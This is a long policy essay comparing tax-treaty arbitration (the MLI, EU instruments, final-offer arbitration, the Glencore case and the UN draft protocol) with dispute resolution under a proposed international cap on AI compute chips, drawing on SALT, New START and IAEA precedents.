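Part VI of the MLI adds a similar procedure to existing treaties if both states have chosen it. The waiting period is two years, though a state can insist on three. Each authority then has 60 days to appoint one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators have another 60 days to choose a chair, who cannot be a national or resident of either state. All three must know international tax and be independent of both tax administrations. If an authority misses its deadline, a senior OECD official makes the appointment. Unless the authorities agree otherwise, each pays for its own arbitrator and they share the other costs.

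The decision stops binding the states if the taxpayer keeps litigating the same issue, or if a court in one of the states holds it invalid. States can also choose a rule that gives their authorities three months to replace the decision with their own settlement.

In the machine sale between sister companies, if both authorities had all the information by the end of June 2027 but had not agreed two years later, the group could ask for arbitration in July 2029. If everyone took all the time allowed for appointments, the panel would have a chair at the end of October, about five years after the sale.

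### How many states have accepted it

About a third of the jurisdictions in the MLI have opted in to arbitration, according to two 2026 sources. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance and opposes this form of arbitration, counts 37 of 107 in its *submission to Workstream III on Dispute Prevention and Resolution (post-Fifth Session)*. *Private justice public Loss*, by the British investigative think tank TaxWatch, gives 34 of 110. Jurisdictions can opt in after signing, so counts from different dates will differ.

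Arbitration is rarer than that share suggests, because both parties to a treaty must opt in. The 107 jurisdictions form 5,671 possible pairs, and the 37 that opted in form only 666, or about 12 per cent. Some of those 666 pairs have no tax treaty, or have one that the MLI does not cover. Others, such as Britain and Switzerland, already had arbitration in their bilateral treaty.

Most jurisdictions that opt in also exclude some cases. The Tax Justice Network finds that only about 10 of the 37 made no reservation about which cases can go to a panel. Germany and Spain exclude cases that involve their anti-avoidance rules, and Portugal and France exclude cases of double non-taxation. Canada limits arbitration to certain treaty articles. France and Hungary exclude cases that both authorities agree are unsuitable. So even governments that favour arbitration tend to exclude disputes in which they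 suspect abuse.

### The European Union's two systems

EU members agreed on compulsory arbitration in 1990, long before the OECD added it to its Model. Their Arbitration Convention took effect in 1995 and covers only transfer pricing and the division of profit between a company and its foreign branches. A 2017 directive covers any dispute about a treaty that relieves double taxation. It applies to complaints made from July 2019 about tax years starting in 2018 or later.

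| | 1990 convention | 2017 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Time for negotiation | Two years, which the authorities can extend with the companies' consent | Two years, plus one if an authority gives reasons |
| If a state does not help set up the panel | The taxpayer has no direct remedy | The taxpayer can ask a national court to appoint members |
| Time for the panel's opinion | Six months | Six months, plus three if needed |
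| After the opinion | The authorities have six months to agree on something else, or must follow it | The same |
| Cases a state can keep out | Those involving serious penalties | Those involving penalties for fraud, wilful default or gross negligence, and those without double taxation |
| Publication | Only if the authorities and companies agree | At least a summary |

When the European Commission proposed the directive in 2016, it estimated that there were about 900 double taxation disputes in the EU, worth €10.5 billion in total, or nearly €12 million each on average. Only a few cases are known to have reached a panel under the convention. The first, a dispute between France and Italy over the Electrolux group, ended in 2003, eight years after the convention took effect. Companies may have been settling under the threat of arbitration, but it is at least as good an explanation that the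 convention provided no remedy if a government missed the deadline for appointing panel members.

The directive fixes this by bringing in the courts. It also lets a panel decide whether a complaint is admissible when one state accepts it and the other rejects it. But the states have six months to accept a complaint and two years to negotiate, so even one filed on the first possible day could not have reached a panel before 2022.

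### Reasoned opinions and final offers

Under both EU instruments, the panel normally writes its own reasoned opinion, so if it thinks the machine was worth 72, it can set the price at 72.

The MLI's standard method is final-offer arbitration, also called baseball arbitration because American baseball uses it to set players' salaries. Each authority submits one proposal, and the panel must choose one of them unchanged, by majority vote. The panel gives no reasons, and its decision sets no precedent. Suppose A proposes a price of 80 and B proposes 65. A panel that favours 72 chooses 65, because that is 7 away and 80 is 8 away. A then taxes a profit of 15 and B a profit of 35. These add up to the correct total of 50, but A taxes 7 less than the panel thought right.

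States that dislike final-offer arbitration can reserve the right to use reasoned opinions instead. TaxWatch reports that only 25 of the MLI's 110 signatories have accepted the final-offer method.

For the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, H could offer to take 40,000 units and O could propose that H take 70,000. If the panel's own estimate is 60,000, H's offer is 20,000 away and O's is 10,000 away, so the panel adopts O's. H then counts 70,000 units and reaches its cap of 250,000, while O counts 30,000 and has room for 50,000 more. Under a reasoned opinion, H would have counted 60,000 and had room for 10,000 more.

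H could have done much better with a less ambitious offer. An offer of 51,000 would have been 9,000 from the panel's figure and would have won, making the result 19,000 units lower than it actually was. O could have answered by coming down to 68,000, H by going up to 53,000, and so on until both reached 60,000 and had nothing left to arbitrate.

In *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?* (1966), which was about labour disputes, Carl Stevens argued for final offers mainly because they discourage extreme positions. Under ordinary arbitration, each side may expect the panel to split the difference and may therefore take an extreme position. If H and O expected this, H would say it should take 20,000 units and O would say H should take 70,000, the two ends of the range that keeps both within their caps. The panel would settle on 45,000, and a side that had opened with a reasonable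 offer would have done worse. Under final-offer arbitration, the panel must choose one side's offer, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

### When the offers stay apart

H and O would meet at 60,000 only if they knew the panel's estimate, and they have to guess it. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that uncertainty about the arbitrator can keep the best offers far apart. If both sides care only about the average result and share the same beliefs about the panel, the gap between their best offers is:

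1 ÷ (probability density of the panel's estimate at its midpoint)

For a bell-shaped distribution, this is about 2.5 times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the estimate might vary. Suppose H and O both expect an estimate of about 55,000.

| Standard deviation of the panel's estimate | H's best offer | O's best proposal for H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 0 |
| 4,000 | about 50,000 | about 60,000 | 10,000 |
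| 12,000 | about 40,000 | about 70,000 | 30,000 |

The last row gives the offers in the example. H has no reason to offer 42,000 instead of 40,000. The higher offer would move the midpoint between the two offers up by 1,000, raising H's chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. Because H takes about 30,000 fewer units if it wins, the better odds would lower the number it expects to take by about 1,000. But H already wins half the time, and in those cases it would take 2,000 more units, which adds 1,000 on average. The two effects cancel, and the same reasoning applies to O's offer.

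The gap would be smaller if the agreement specified which facts the panel should weigh, because both sides could then predict its estimate better. If the agreement required the panel to leave H and O equal room under their caps, for example, both sides could be almost certain that the estimate would be 45,000. Without any instruction, the panel might favour equal room, a split in proportion to the caps, or whatever its chair thinks fair.

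The parties may settle even when their offers are far apart, because both may dislike the risk of a panel decision. If H and O each have an even chance of winning, the average result is that H takes 55,000. If each would give up 3,000 units for certainty, both would prefer any settlement between 52,000 and 58,000 to a decision. But if each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, H expects to take 46,000 and will accept at most 49,000, while O expects H to take 64,000 and will accept no less than 61,000. No number satisfies both, so they go to the panel, and one of them loses a case it expected to win.

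Experiments have not shown that final-offer arbitration produces more settlements than conventional arbitration. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1992), pairs of people bargained for money under different rules. Pairs facing final-offer arbitration failed to agree at least as often as pairs facing conventional arbitration, and disputes became less common when they cost more.

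Final offers also work poorly for yes-or-no questions. If the dispute is whether O's seven buildings form one cluster, neither side has a middle position to move towards. The MLI allows for this in tax by letting authorities make alternative proposals, for example one amount if a company has a taxable branch and another if it does not.

### Whether the threat speeds up settlement

Supporters of tax arbitration argue that its main value is in encouraging authorities to settle cases before they reach a panel. In August 2026 Switzerland, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan told UN negotiators that arbitration gives authorities an important incentive to settle earlier, according to the Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). Freshfields, a law firm that advises large companies, says in *MAPping unchartered territory* that arbitration should stop talks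 from drifting. In 2023 OECD speakers similarly linked progress on timeliness to treaties with arbitration.

The claim that the threat of arbitration speeds up settlement is plausible, since an official who knows that a panel will otherwise decide has a reason to prepare the position paper this year instead of next. But nobody can observe how long the same case would have taken without the threat. The countries that accept arbitration are mostly rich ones with experienced tax authorities, which might settle quickly anyway. Panels could be rare because the threat works well, but also because companies are afraid to annoy a tax office they deal with every year, or because a government can block the panel, as under the 1990 convention. Comparing similar cases between the same two countries before and after they adopted arbitration would provide better evidence than a low number of panels.

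There is at least one very large case in which the threat did not produce a settlement.

### Glencore and the diverted profits tax

Glencore is a mining and commodity trading group based in Switzerland. TaxWatch reports that its British oil trading company, Glencore Energy UK, pays 80 per cent of its operating profit to its indirect parent company in the Swiss canton of Zug in return for working capital, insurance against losses, access to storage and ships, and advice. The current contract dates from 2013 and replaced a similar arrangement from 2009. HMRC, the British tax authority, began questioning the payments in about 2011.

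In 2015 Britain introduced the diverted profits tax, a 25 per cent charge on profits that large companies shift abroad through arrangements without enough economic substance. The company has to pay within 30 days and dispute the charge afterwards. In November 2016 HMRC sent Glencore Energy UK a notice for £21.3 million, covering nine months of 2015. HMRC valued the more unusual services of Glencore's Swiss company at nothing, because it thought Glencore had not shown what they were.

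Glencore asked the High Court to overturn the notice as irrational. In *Glencore v HMRC*, the court refused in 2017, noting that the law already gave the company a review by an HMRC officer and then an appeal to a tax tribunal. The Court of Appeal agreed. It found that HMRC's decision to value the services at zero was rational, but did not decide whether the tax was due.

The appeal reached the tax tribunal in 2019, and Glencore asked it to wait while the British and Swiss authorities negotiated. HMRC objected, although its own competent authority had written that the case was "most definitely within MAP". The tribunal sided with Glencore. Freshfields, which was advising the company, explains that the treaty between Britain and Switzerland lets a taxpayer demand arbitration after three years, but not on any issue that a national court has already decided. If the tribunal had ruled first,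 Glencore would have lost that right on every issue in the ruling. The tribunal thought the taxpayer was entitled to choose between appeal and negotiation, though PwC's *UK tax tribunal sets out approach to concurrent MAP and domestic litigation* notes that the tribunal's decision does not bind later cases.

Glencore's *Half-Year Report 2026* (2026) puts HMRC's assessments for 2007 to 2023 at $2,162 million. It says that the two authorities could not reach a settlement, which entitled the group to independent arbitration, and that the group intended to start one "in the near future". The Tax Justice Network went further later that month, writing that Britain had been forced to accept arbitration of the diverted profits tax. By Glencore's account, nobody had yet started the arbitration.

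It is also unclear whether a panel could decide the whole dispute. About three quarters of the sum is diverted profits tax, which HMRC told TaxWatch is outside the treaty. Glencore argues that this tax is substantially the same as corporation tax, which the treaty covers. The panel might have to settle that disagreement before it could set a price. Britain has avoided the question for the future by replacing the tax, in a law of March 2026, with a charge that is legally part of corporation tax.

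The case is weak evidence that the threat of arbitration doesn't work, because for a long time arbitration was not imminent. Britain and Switzerland had no rules for running an arbitration until 2021. TaxWatch says the three years start when the taxpayer has supplied all the required information, and Glencore expected to qualify in May 2026. The three years therefore probably started in about May 2023, nearly four years after the tribunal paused the appeal. HMRC also had little financial reason to hurry, since Glencore had already paid more than £1 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *Glencore Looks to Resolve $1 Billion Tax Charge With HMRC* reports that the group expects to recover a "significant chunk" of what it has paid.

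Two of the three procedures in the 2021 rules use final offers, and TaxWatch warns that Britain could lose its entire claim under them. Suppose, to simplify, that Britain asks for the full $2,162 million, Switzerland proposes that Britain get nothing, and the panel thinks $900 million is right. Switzerland's offer is closer to the panel's figure, so Britain gets nothing. If Britain had asked for $1,500 million, it would have won and received $600 million more than the panel thought it deserved. The risk therefore comes largely from making an extreme offer. HMRC may find it hard to make a moderate one, because under its own rules for disputes with taxpayers it should not split the difference in all-or-nothing cases. HMRC says, however, that those rules do not apply to negotiations between states.

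### Objections to tax arbitration

The oldest objection to mandatory arbitration is that it infringes national sovereignty. According to TaxWatch, the OECD's tax committee rejected compulsory arbitration in the 1980s as "an unacceptable surrender of fiscal sovereignty". India has long opposed it on this ground, and Brazil has traditionally left it out of its treaties. The Philippines told the UN negotiators in August that binding arbitration conflicts with its constitution and with the final authority of its courts over tax. The African Group of states does not want it in the new UN protocol, even as an option.

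The usual reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and that signing has already limited its taxing rights. This is a good answer to the claim that arbitration is illegitimate in itself, but it does not help a government whose constitution reserves such decisions for its courts, or one that fears investors and richer treaty partners will press it to accept an option it does not want. The worry is not confined to poorer countries. Mexico, Britain and the African Group have all asked that the protocol address cases where foreign investors take tax disputes to arbitrators under investment treaties.

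Arbitrators' fees are a more practical problem, though staff time probably matters more. An authority with a handful of officials and a long queue of cases will reach the deadline before it has finished its analysis, and will then face a better-prepared opponent before the panel. India and Nigeria want the UN protocol to allow three years for negotiation instead of two, and developing countries generally found the draft's deadlines too rigid. Final-offer arbitration saves some money because the panel writes no opinion, but a longer deadline and paid technical help would do more for an understaffed authority. The longer deadline would also make the taxpayer wait longer.

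Supporters have a weaker case for the secrecy. Under the 2021 British and Swiss rules, the taxpayer can veto publication, and a panel choosing between final offers must not explain its choice. Sol Picciotto, a law professor, objects in the TaxWatch report to settling important tax questions through "procedures cloaked in total secrecy". The EU directive protects companies' legitimate business secrets but still requires at least a summary to be published. Arbitration often replaces negotiated settlements, which are usually secret too, but in Glencore's case it would replace a public court hearing.

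Critics also worry about who the arbitrators will be. People with enough experience of international tax have often worked for large companies or for the tax authorities of rich countries, and may see a disputed price as those employers did. Letting each side appoint one member and barring the two states' nationals from the chair reduces the problem only if there are enough qualified people from elsewhere. The Tax Justice Network would replace panels with a UN court of permanent judges, whom the parties could not choose and who would publish their decisions. That would answer the objections about secrecy and selection, but a state that rejects a panel to protect its sovereignty has little reason to prefer a standing court.

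CFS's *Submission on Draft of UNFCITC Protocol 2* (2025), from a research centre in Nairobi, warns that the standard compromise of making arbitration optional could let powerful states use it when they expect to win and avoid it when they expect to lose. The submission proposes a presumption that a procedure available in one dispute is also available in similar ones.

### The United Nations draft

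These objections now affect the text of a treaty. Governments are negotiating a UN convention on tax cooperation, with a separate protocol on disputes. The UN's *Co-Leads' Concept Note on Ideas for Potential Solutions* (2025) described the protocol as a possible universal framework designed to offer a choice of procedures. The first full draft (A/AC.298/CRP.34) came out on 20 July 2026. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) explains that the draft is built around the mutual agreement procedure and adds mediation, conciliation and arbitration. The United Nations would keep lists of people qualified to act in each.

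Almost every delegation at the August session in New York wanted states to be able to opt out of particular procedures, the Tax Justice Network reports. The officials leading the talks confirmed that arbitration would not be compulsory. Delegates mainly disagreed about who could start it. The draft lets either state's authority demand it, as the UN's model treaty does, and the African Group objected that this forces arbitration on the other state. Germany, Singapore and Britain wanted the taxpayer to make the request, as under the OECD Model. Switzerland and Russia suggested letting states consent case by case.

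Case-by-case consent would satisfy most objections about sovereignty, but it removes the threat of arbitration. A state content with delay can refuse, and the other state then has no more options than it had before.

According to the Tax Justice Network, the draft also differs from the MLI in not letting states limit the types of case that go to a panel. About 27 of the 37 jurisdictions that chose arbitration under the MLI set such limits, so the network's prediction that few states would accept the procedure as drafted seems reasonable. The African Group was more open to mediation and conciliation, in which an outsider helps the authorities to agree or suggests a solution, as long as both remain voluntary. South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, also asks for enough flexibility to attract broad participation.

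After August, the open questions were whether arbitration would remain an option, who could start it, and whether states could exclude sensitive cases. EY expected revised drafts before the sixth session, which opened in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to end on 11 December. Three more sessions are to follow in 2027, and the final texts should go to the General Assembly that September.

### What a panel could decide about chips

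Only about a third of the MLI's members accept arbitration over money, so few governments would probably let three outside arbitrators set their chip totals without limits. In the final-offer example, H's count could change by 30,000 units depending on which offer won. That is 12 per cent of H's cap but only 3 per cent of O's, so the state with the smaller cap takes the larger risk. The United States and China seem even less likely to agree, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets each of them block its council's decisions, and a binding panel would take that power away.

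States might still accept arbitration panels for narrow questions, especially if they agreed to them before knowing which side of a dispute they would be on. The easiest question is probably how to rate a new chip model. If H values each chip at 2.4 H100-equivalents and O values it at 2, engineers can run an agreed set of tests and publish one figure for all states to use. A government that gains from a high rating in one dispute may lose from it in the next, so it has less reason to insist on a panel that favors it.

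Panels could also decide whether neighbouring buildings form one cluster, when a shipment arrived, or which company is the ultimate parent of an owner. The answers depend on evidence or on the wording of the agreement, and the same questions will come up again. The panel should publish its reasons, with business secrets removed, so that H and O don't have to arbitrate about every group of buildings. Final-offer arbitration would settle the dispute over one site without giving them guidance for the next.

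Final offers are more useful for dividing a cluster that neither state can fit under its cap, because there is no correct answer for a panel to explain. The technical body would first check that each offer kept both states within their caps. The agreement should also set a goal for the panel, such as equal room under the two caps, because otherwise H and O would have little reason to narrow the 30,000-unit gap between their offers.

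States would be more willing to accept such a panel if the agreement limited how far a decision could move a state's total. Suppose the limit were 5 per cent of the state's cap, which is 12,500 units for H. If the panel could not hear cases in which the offers were further apart than that, O could avoid arbitration by making an extreme proposal. It would be better for the panel to hear those cases and move H's provisional total by at most 12,500 units. H currently counts all 100,000 units of the cluster, so even the largest reduction would leave it over its cap, but it would have to switch off 17,500 chips instead of 30,000.

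Starting a case should not require both states' consent at the time of the dispute. When the host, H, provisionally counts a disputed cluster, delay burdens H but not O, so O would refuse. H, O or the company that owns the cluster should each be able to ask for a panel after a short period for negotiation. Unlike a taxpayer in a tax dispute, the company should not be able to reject the result, because it would then be deciding which government had to fit the cluster under its cap.

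Two years of negotiation and four months of appointments would use up much of the period when a chip is most valuable. Negotiators could appoint a standing group of arbitrators when the agreement took effect and give a panel 30 days to decide a rating or a shipping date. H and O would then have to agree on the arbitrators before either knew what the first dispute would be about.

The panel should not rule on the level of each cap, the ownership of disputed territory or accusations of deliberate cheating. Governments would treat all three as political decisions, and a state that lost on one of them before three arbitrators might leave the agreement.

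## Whether the tax precedent carries over to compute

If arbitrators must stay out of accusations of cheating, someone has to distinguish cheating from an honest disagreement about a count. Tax treaties offer little help with this because two tax authorities rarely suspect each other of hiding a taxpayer's income. Chip disputes also differ from tax disputes in other ways, some of which could make a procedure borrowed from tax treaties fail.

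The argument for borrowing one has five premises:

1. The two states agree on the facts and differ only about how to classify them.
2. They can show each other the evidence.
3. A settlement between them harms no third state.
4. If the settlement turns out to be wrong, they can correct it later.
5. Each state complies because it will need the other's cooperation again.

If these premises hold as well for chips as for income, H and O can settle their dispute over the cluster much as A and B settled theirs over the machine. Tax disputes don't fully meet every premise either, so a weak premise is a serious problem only if it is much weaker for chips than for income and no change to the procedure would make up for it.

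Arms control is the obvious alternative precedent. Scher and colleagues modelled the disputes article of their draft treaty partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Two commissions of American and Soviet or Russian officials faced a problem closer to that of H and O, because they dealt with disputed counts. The Standing Consultative Commission handled questions about the 1972 SALT I agreements, which restricted new missile launchers and, in the ABM Treaty, missile defences. The Bilateral Consultative Commission did the same for New START, a 2010 treaty that capped launchers and warheads. Neither could impose a decision, so both resembled tax negotiation without arbitration.

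### Classification and concealment

Chips suit negotiation better than income does in one respect, because inspectors can walk through the cluster that H and O are arguing about. A and B had to argue about what an unrelated buyer would have paid for the machine in a hypothetical sale. Once both governments accept a count of 100,000 H100-equivalents, negotiators only have to decide which state counts them, and they can settle that by a rule or a bargain.

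The Standing Consultative Commission settled a dispute of this kind, according to a State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). SALT I banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1972. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a different design at several missile sites. The Soviet Union replied that these were protected posts for controlling launches, not launchers. The United States kept collecting intelligence during the commission's talks, concluded that the explanation was true, and closed the matter in early 1977.

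Another case concerned a radar that the Soviet Union installed on the Kamchatka Peninsula in 1975. The ABM Treaty allowed such a radar at an existing test range, but Kamchatka was not on the United States' 1972 list of ranges. The two sides agreed that Kamchatka was a test range, that the Soviet Union had only one other, and that any new range would need agreement. This settlement resembles a general agreement under Article 25(3) because it also covered later cases.

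Now suppose K suspects H of keeping another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building, and H denies it. K learns nothing from the denial, because an honest government and a cheating one would both deny it. The two sides can't compromise on 10,000 either, because the chips are either there or not. If K thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the chips existed, it should still think so after the denial. But if inspectors search, with a four in five chance of finding such a building if it exists, and find nothing, the chance that the chips exist falls to about 8 per cent.

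Inspectors also have to know where to search. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing. Satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. They would probably find K's 20,000 chips in one building but might not find them if they were split among four buildings of 5,000 each.

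The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, treats disputes about interpretation differently from disputes about verification. Its standard safeguards agreement sends disputes about interpretation to three arbitrators if negotiation fails. If the agency's board finds that inspectors cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing, that finding cannot go to arbitration, but the board can report it to the UN Security Council. When material moves between countries, the agreement makes the exporting state responsible for it until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives.

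When a state's nuclear records do not match what inspectors measure, the International Atomic Energy Agency asks the state for an explanation rather than settling on a figure in the middle. If the answer is inadequate, the agency can request a special inspection. It did this with North Korea in 1993, after its own measurements and, as Scher and colleagues note, intelligence from member states pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had identified the problem correctly but could not force the state to allow the inspection.

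Concealment can be hard to separate from disagreement about classification, because a cheating state can present one as the other. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but made an exception for radars that track objects in space. The Soviet Union claimed the exception for years, and the treaty's commission did not resolve the matter. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

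The Krasnoyarsk and silo disputes looked alike because in each, both sides knew that the structure existed but disagreed about its purpose. They differed in facts that one side knew and the other had to find out. A chip authority should therefore be able to send any case to the technical body when the answer depends on something that only the other side can see. If H says that 20,000 chips belong in O's total because people in O control them, inspectors should check who controls them before anyone negotiates over the number.

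### When both sides know the facts and still disagree

In one dispute under New START, the talks failed even though the physical facts were fairly clear. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States modified 41 B-52H bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and sealed four missile tubes on each of 14 submarines, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. It then stopped counting those bombers and tubes. Russia objected in 2018 that it "could not confirm" the changes had worked, the Arms Control Association reports.

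The Organization for World Peace's *Russia Raises Concerns Over U.S. Compliance With Nuclear Treaty* reports that by May 2021 Russia was disputing 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four silos. In February 2018 the United States had declared 800 launchers, the treaty's limit. Adding the 101 disputed ones would have brought the total to 901. The United States insisted it was complying.

The dispute over the tubes was mostly about how permanent a change must be. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018) argues that the Navy could reverse the work, so the tubes should still have counted as launchers without missiles. It says the United States should have filled them with concrete, or done something similar, to exclude them. Washington considered this kind of question legitimate for Russian launchers. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025)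 had to list any Russian conversion method that remained ambiguous after Russia had demonstrated it in the commission.

The two governments extended the treaty in early 2021 despite the dispute. But the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* records that the dispute was still open in late 2023. The treaty's term ended in February 2026.

Neither side had to give anything up to close the silo case once the Americans believed the Soviet explanation. Conceding the point about the tubes, by contrast, would have put the United States 56 launchers over its limit. H is in a similar position with the cluster, so it too may refuse to concede even if both sides agree on the facts. This is a reason to have an ordered test, and a panel for narrow questions, even when nobody suspects anyone of hiding chips.

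Vague definitions make such disputes harder. SALT I barred the Soviet Union from replacing "light" missiles with "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When a much larger Soviet missile appeared, the United States raised the issue in the commission in 1975. The commission deferred the question, and the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, settled it by defining the term by weight. A new kind of chip could cause the same trouble in an agreement without a common table of ratings. New START had a provision for new kinds of weapons, but it only called for the parties to raise their concerns in the commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019).

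### What each side can show the other

Both tax authorities can see the group's contracts and accounts, and confidentiality rules require each to keep them from outsiders such as competitors and the press. With a military cluster, the information has to be kept from the other government. H may trust O's officials to keep a secret from journalists and still refuse to tell O what H's army is computing.

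Commercial clusters can be nearly as sensitive. The work schedule of U's developer may reveal when it will finish its next model, and H's government may be close to one of the developer's rivals. The draft treaty makes this worse for most members, because its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A company from O would have to accept that the US and Chinese governments, whose companies are its strongest competitors, could read its file. Tax treaties let a state withhold trade secrets, but a state that withheld everything about a cluster would leave the negotiators with nothing to discuss.

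Still, negotiators may not need the most sensitive evidence. What a panel has to see depends on the rule it applies.

| Question | Evidence the panel needs |
|---|---|
| How many H100-equivalents are at the site? | Chip models, serial numbers and a common table of ratings |
| Which state counts them under the site test? | The count and the location |
| Does a proposed split keep both states within their caps? | The count and both registered totals |
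| Do seven buildings form one cluster? | A plan of the network links |
| Which state controls the cluster? | Operating logs, contracts and instructions to staff |
| Do the chips train models or run them? | Records of the work they do |

A panel with only a count in H100-equivalents and an address could answer the first two questions. If it also had both states' registered totals, it could check a proposed split or divide the cluster so that H and O had equal room under their caps. It still could not apply the control test. Nor could it apply the draft treaty's definition of a cluster to the seven buildings, because that definition depends partly on whether the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which a chip count does not show.

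This adds to the case for putting the site first in the ordered test. An army could put its chips in sealed racks and let inspectors check the serial numbers without giving them access to the software. If even the number of military chips were secret, the technical body could publish only H's combined total. A total of 280,000 chips, for example, might include 30,000 on army bases. H would still have to trust the inspectors who knew the breakdown. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues, and chip inspectors could be held to similar rules.

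Baker and colleagues propose methods for checking a data centre's work without revealing the models or data to the other side. If these methods worked, a panel could decide more of the questions in the table. But many of the devices needed do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress on them.

The agreement could let a state keep evidence secret but not gain from doing so. If H said that chips on an army base should not count because they were used only for weather forecasting, it would have to prove this or count them in full. A state might willingly accept the full count to keep a military programme secret. The rule would not help with chips whose existence H denied, because there would be no acknowledged chips to count.

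Secrecy may also help the talks themselves. The Standing Consultative Commission met in private, and Robert Buchheim, then its US commissioner, told the Senate that this had made the exchanges candid and contributed to the commission's success. He was not a neutral judge, but one case supports him. The United States suspected that the Soviet Union had used an air-defence radar to track missiles, which might have been a step towards a banned defence system. It raised the issue without exposing its intelligence sources. The Soviets denied any violation, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

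So private talks can sometimes change what a state does even when the two sides never agree on what it was doing. But SALT I had only two parties, and both took part in the talks. K would be absent from talks between H and O, and might need to know about a private understanding that satisfied them both.

### What a third state can lose

If states A and B agreed to leave some of the profit on the machine untaxed, they would bear most of the loss. A competitor in a third state, K, might complain that its rival paid too little tax, but K's tax office would collect the same amount as before.

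Suppose H and O settle their dispute by counting 50,000 of the cluster's units toward H's total and 30,000 toward O's. The other 20,000 are in neither total.

| | H | O | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other chips | 180,000 | 920,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Share of the cluster | 50,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Reported total | 230,000 | 950,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Cap | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Apparent room | 20,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

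The two states actually have 1,200,000 units, which leaves room for 50,000 more under their joint ceiling. If they add the 70,000 they appear to have room for, the stock rises to 1,270,000, which is 20,000 over the ceiling. Both states gain, and K, which kept to its own cap, loses part of what it received in return.

One such deal would hardly matter in a large agreement. If 40 states had caps totalling 20 million units, a deal that added 20,000 would raise the total by 0.1 per cent. Fifty deals of the same size would add a million units, or 5 per cent, and every pair of states that saw others making such deals would have a reason to do the same.

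Notification would stop the crudest version if H and O had to announce their shares along with the inspectors' count, because anybody could then see that 50,000 and 30,000 do not add up to 100,000. Without that count, K would see only two plausible numbers. A small government also could not read every notification. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 14,700 in New START's first seven years, and an agreement with 40 members would have 780 pairs of states. Small governments would therefore have to rely on the technical body to check that the shares match the total.

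H and O could defeat that check by agreeing on a false cluster size. They might report 80,000 working units and describe the other 20,000 as disabled, so that the shares add up. This resembles the New START dispute, except that both parties to the talks would want the exclusion, so neither would ask whether the chips could be switched back on.

The Standing Consultative Commission's 1974 rules required that reactivating a dismantled launcher take substantially longer than building a new one. Racks with unplugged cables would fail that test, since a technician could reconnect them long before new chips arrived. The draft treaty has a simpler rule, which treats a chip as working until somebody certifies its destruction.

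K should also be able to ask for a recount within, say, 30 days of a settlement. It should be able to challenge the number of chips or their condition, but not how H and O divided them, unless the agreement limits how many units one state can take over from another. If any member could challenge the division itself, every settlement would become a negotiation among all 40. The arithmetic check should be automatic because the draft treaty lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, and a review that needed their approval would be weakest for deals involving either of them.

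With these changes, a bilateral settlement could be about as safe for third states as a tax settlement is. The changes depend on inspectors counting the whole cluster themselves instead of taking the number from H and O.

### Mistakes that a refund cannot correct

Some mistakes about chips are easy to correct. If H took 60,000 units and should have taken 50,000, the authorities can move 10,000 to O at the next count, and the combined total was right throughout. Other mistakes can cause losses that have no remedy, as also happens in other legal systems. Di Filippo, Tombolesi and colleagues point out in *Comparative Legal Insights for the Second Protocol* that a state that wins a World Trade Organization dispute gets no interim relief while the case runs and no compensation for harm suffered in the meantime. They still regard the system as more effective than the one it replaced.

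A mistake that lets extra chips run is harder to correct. If 20,000 H100-equivalents beyond any state's unused allowance ran at half speed for 90 days, they would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly 77 times the draft treaty's ceiling for a single training run. H could later offset that computing by switching off 20,000 other chips for 90 days, but any model trained in the meantime would remain. H could promise to delete it, but models are easy to copy, and no inspector could prove that H had kept no copies.

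Tax law corrects mistakes after the event because money is interchangeable. For chips, the remedy has to come earlier, and the Standing Consultative Commission again provides an example. SALT I let the Soviet Union put more missile launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers. By early 1976 it should have dismantled 51, but it was late with 41. The Soviet side admitted this before the Americans raised it and predicted that it would finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. According to the State Department, the Soviet Union finished on time and kept to the condition on sea trials.

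Soviet dismantling later fell behind schedule. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted 67 launchers that should have been completely dismantled by early October 1976. At least 39 were, and at sites with another 20 the work was essentially complete but some equipment remained. The State Department later judged that none of the launchers could fire missiles or be quickly returned to service. The hold on new submarines was the useful part of the arrangement because it kept the delays from producing a larger force at sea.

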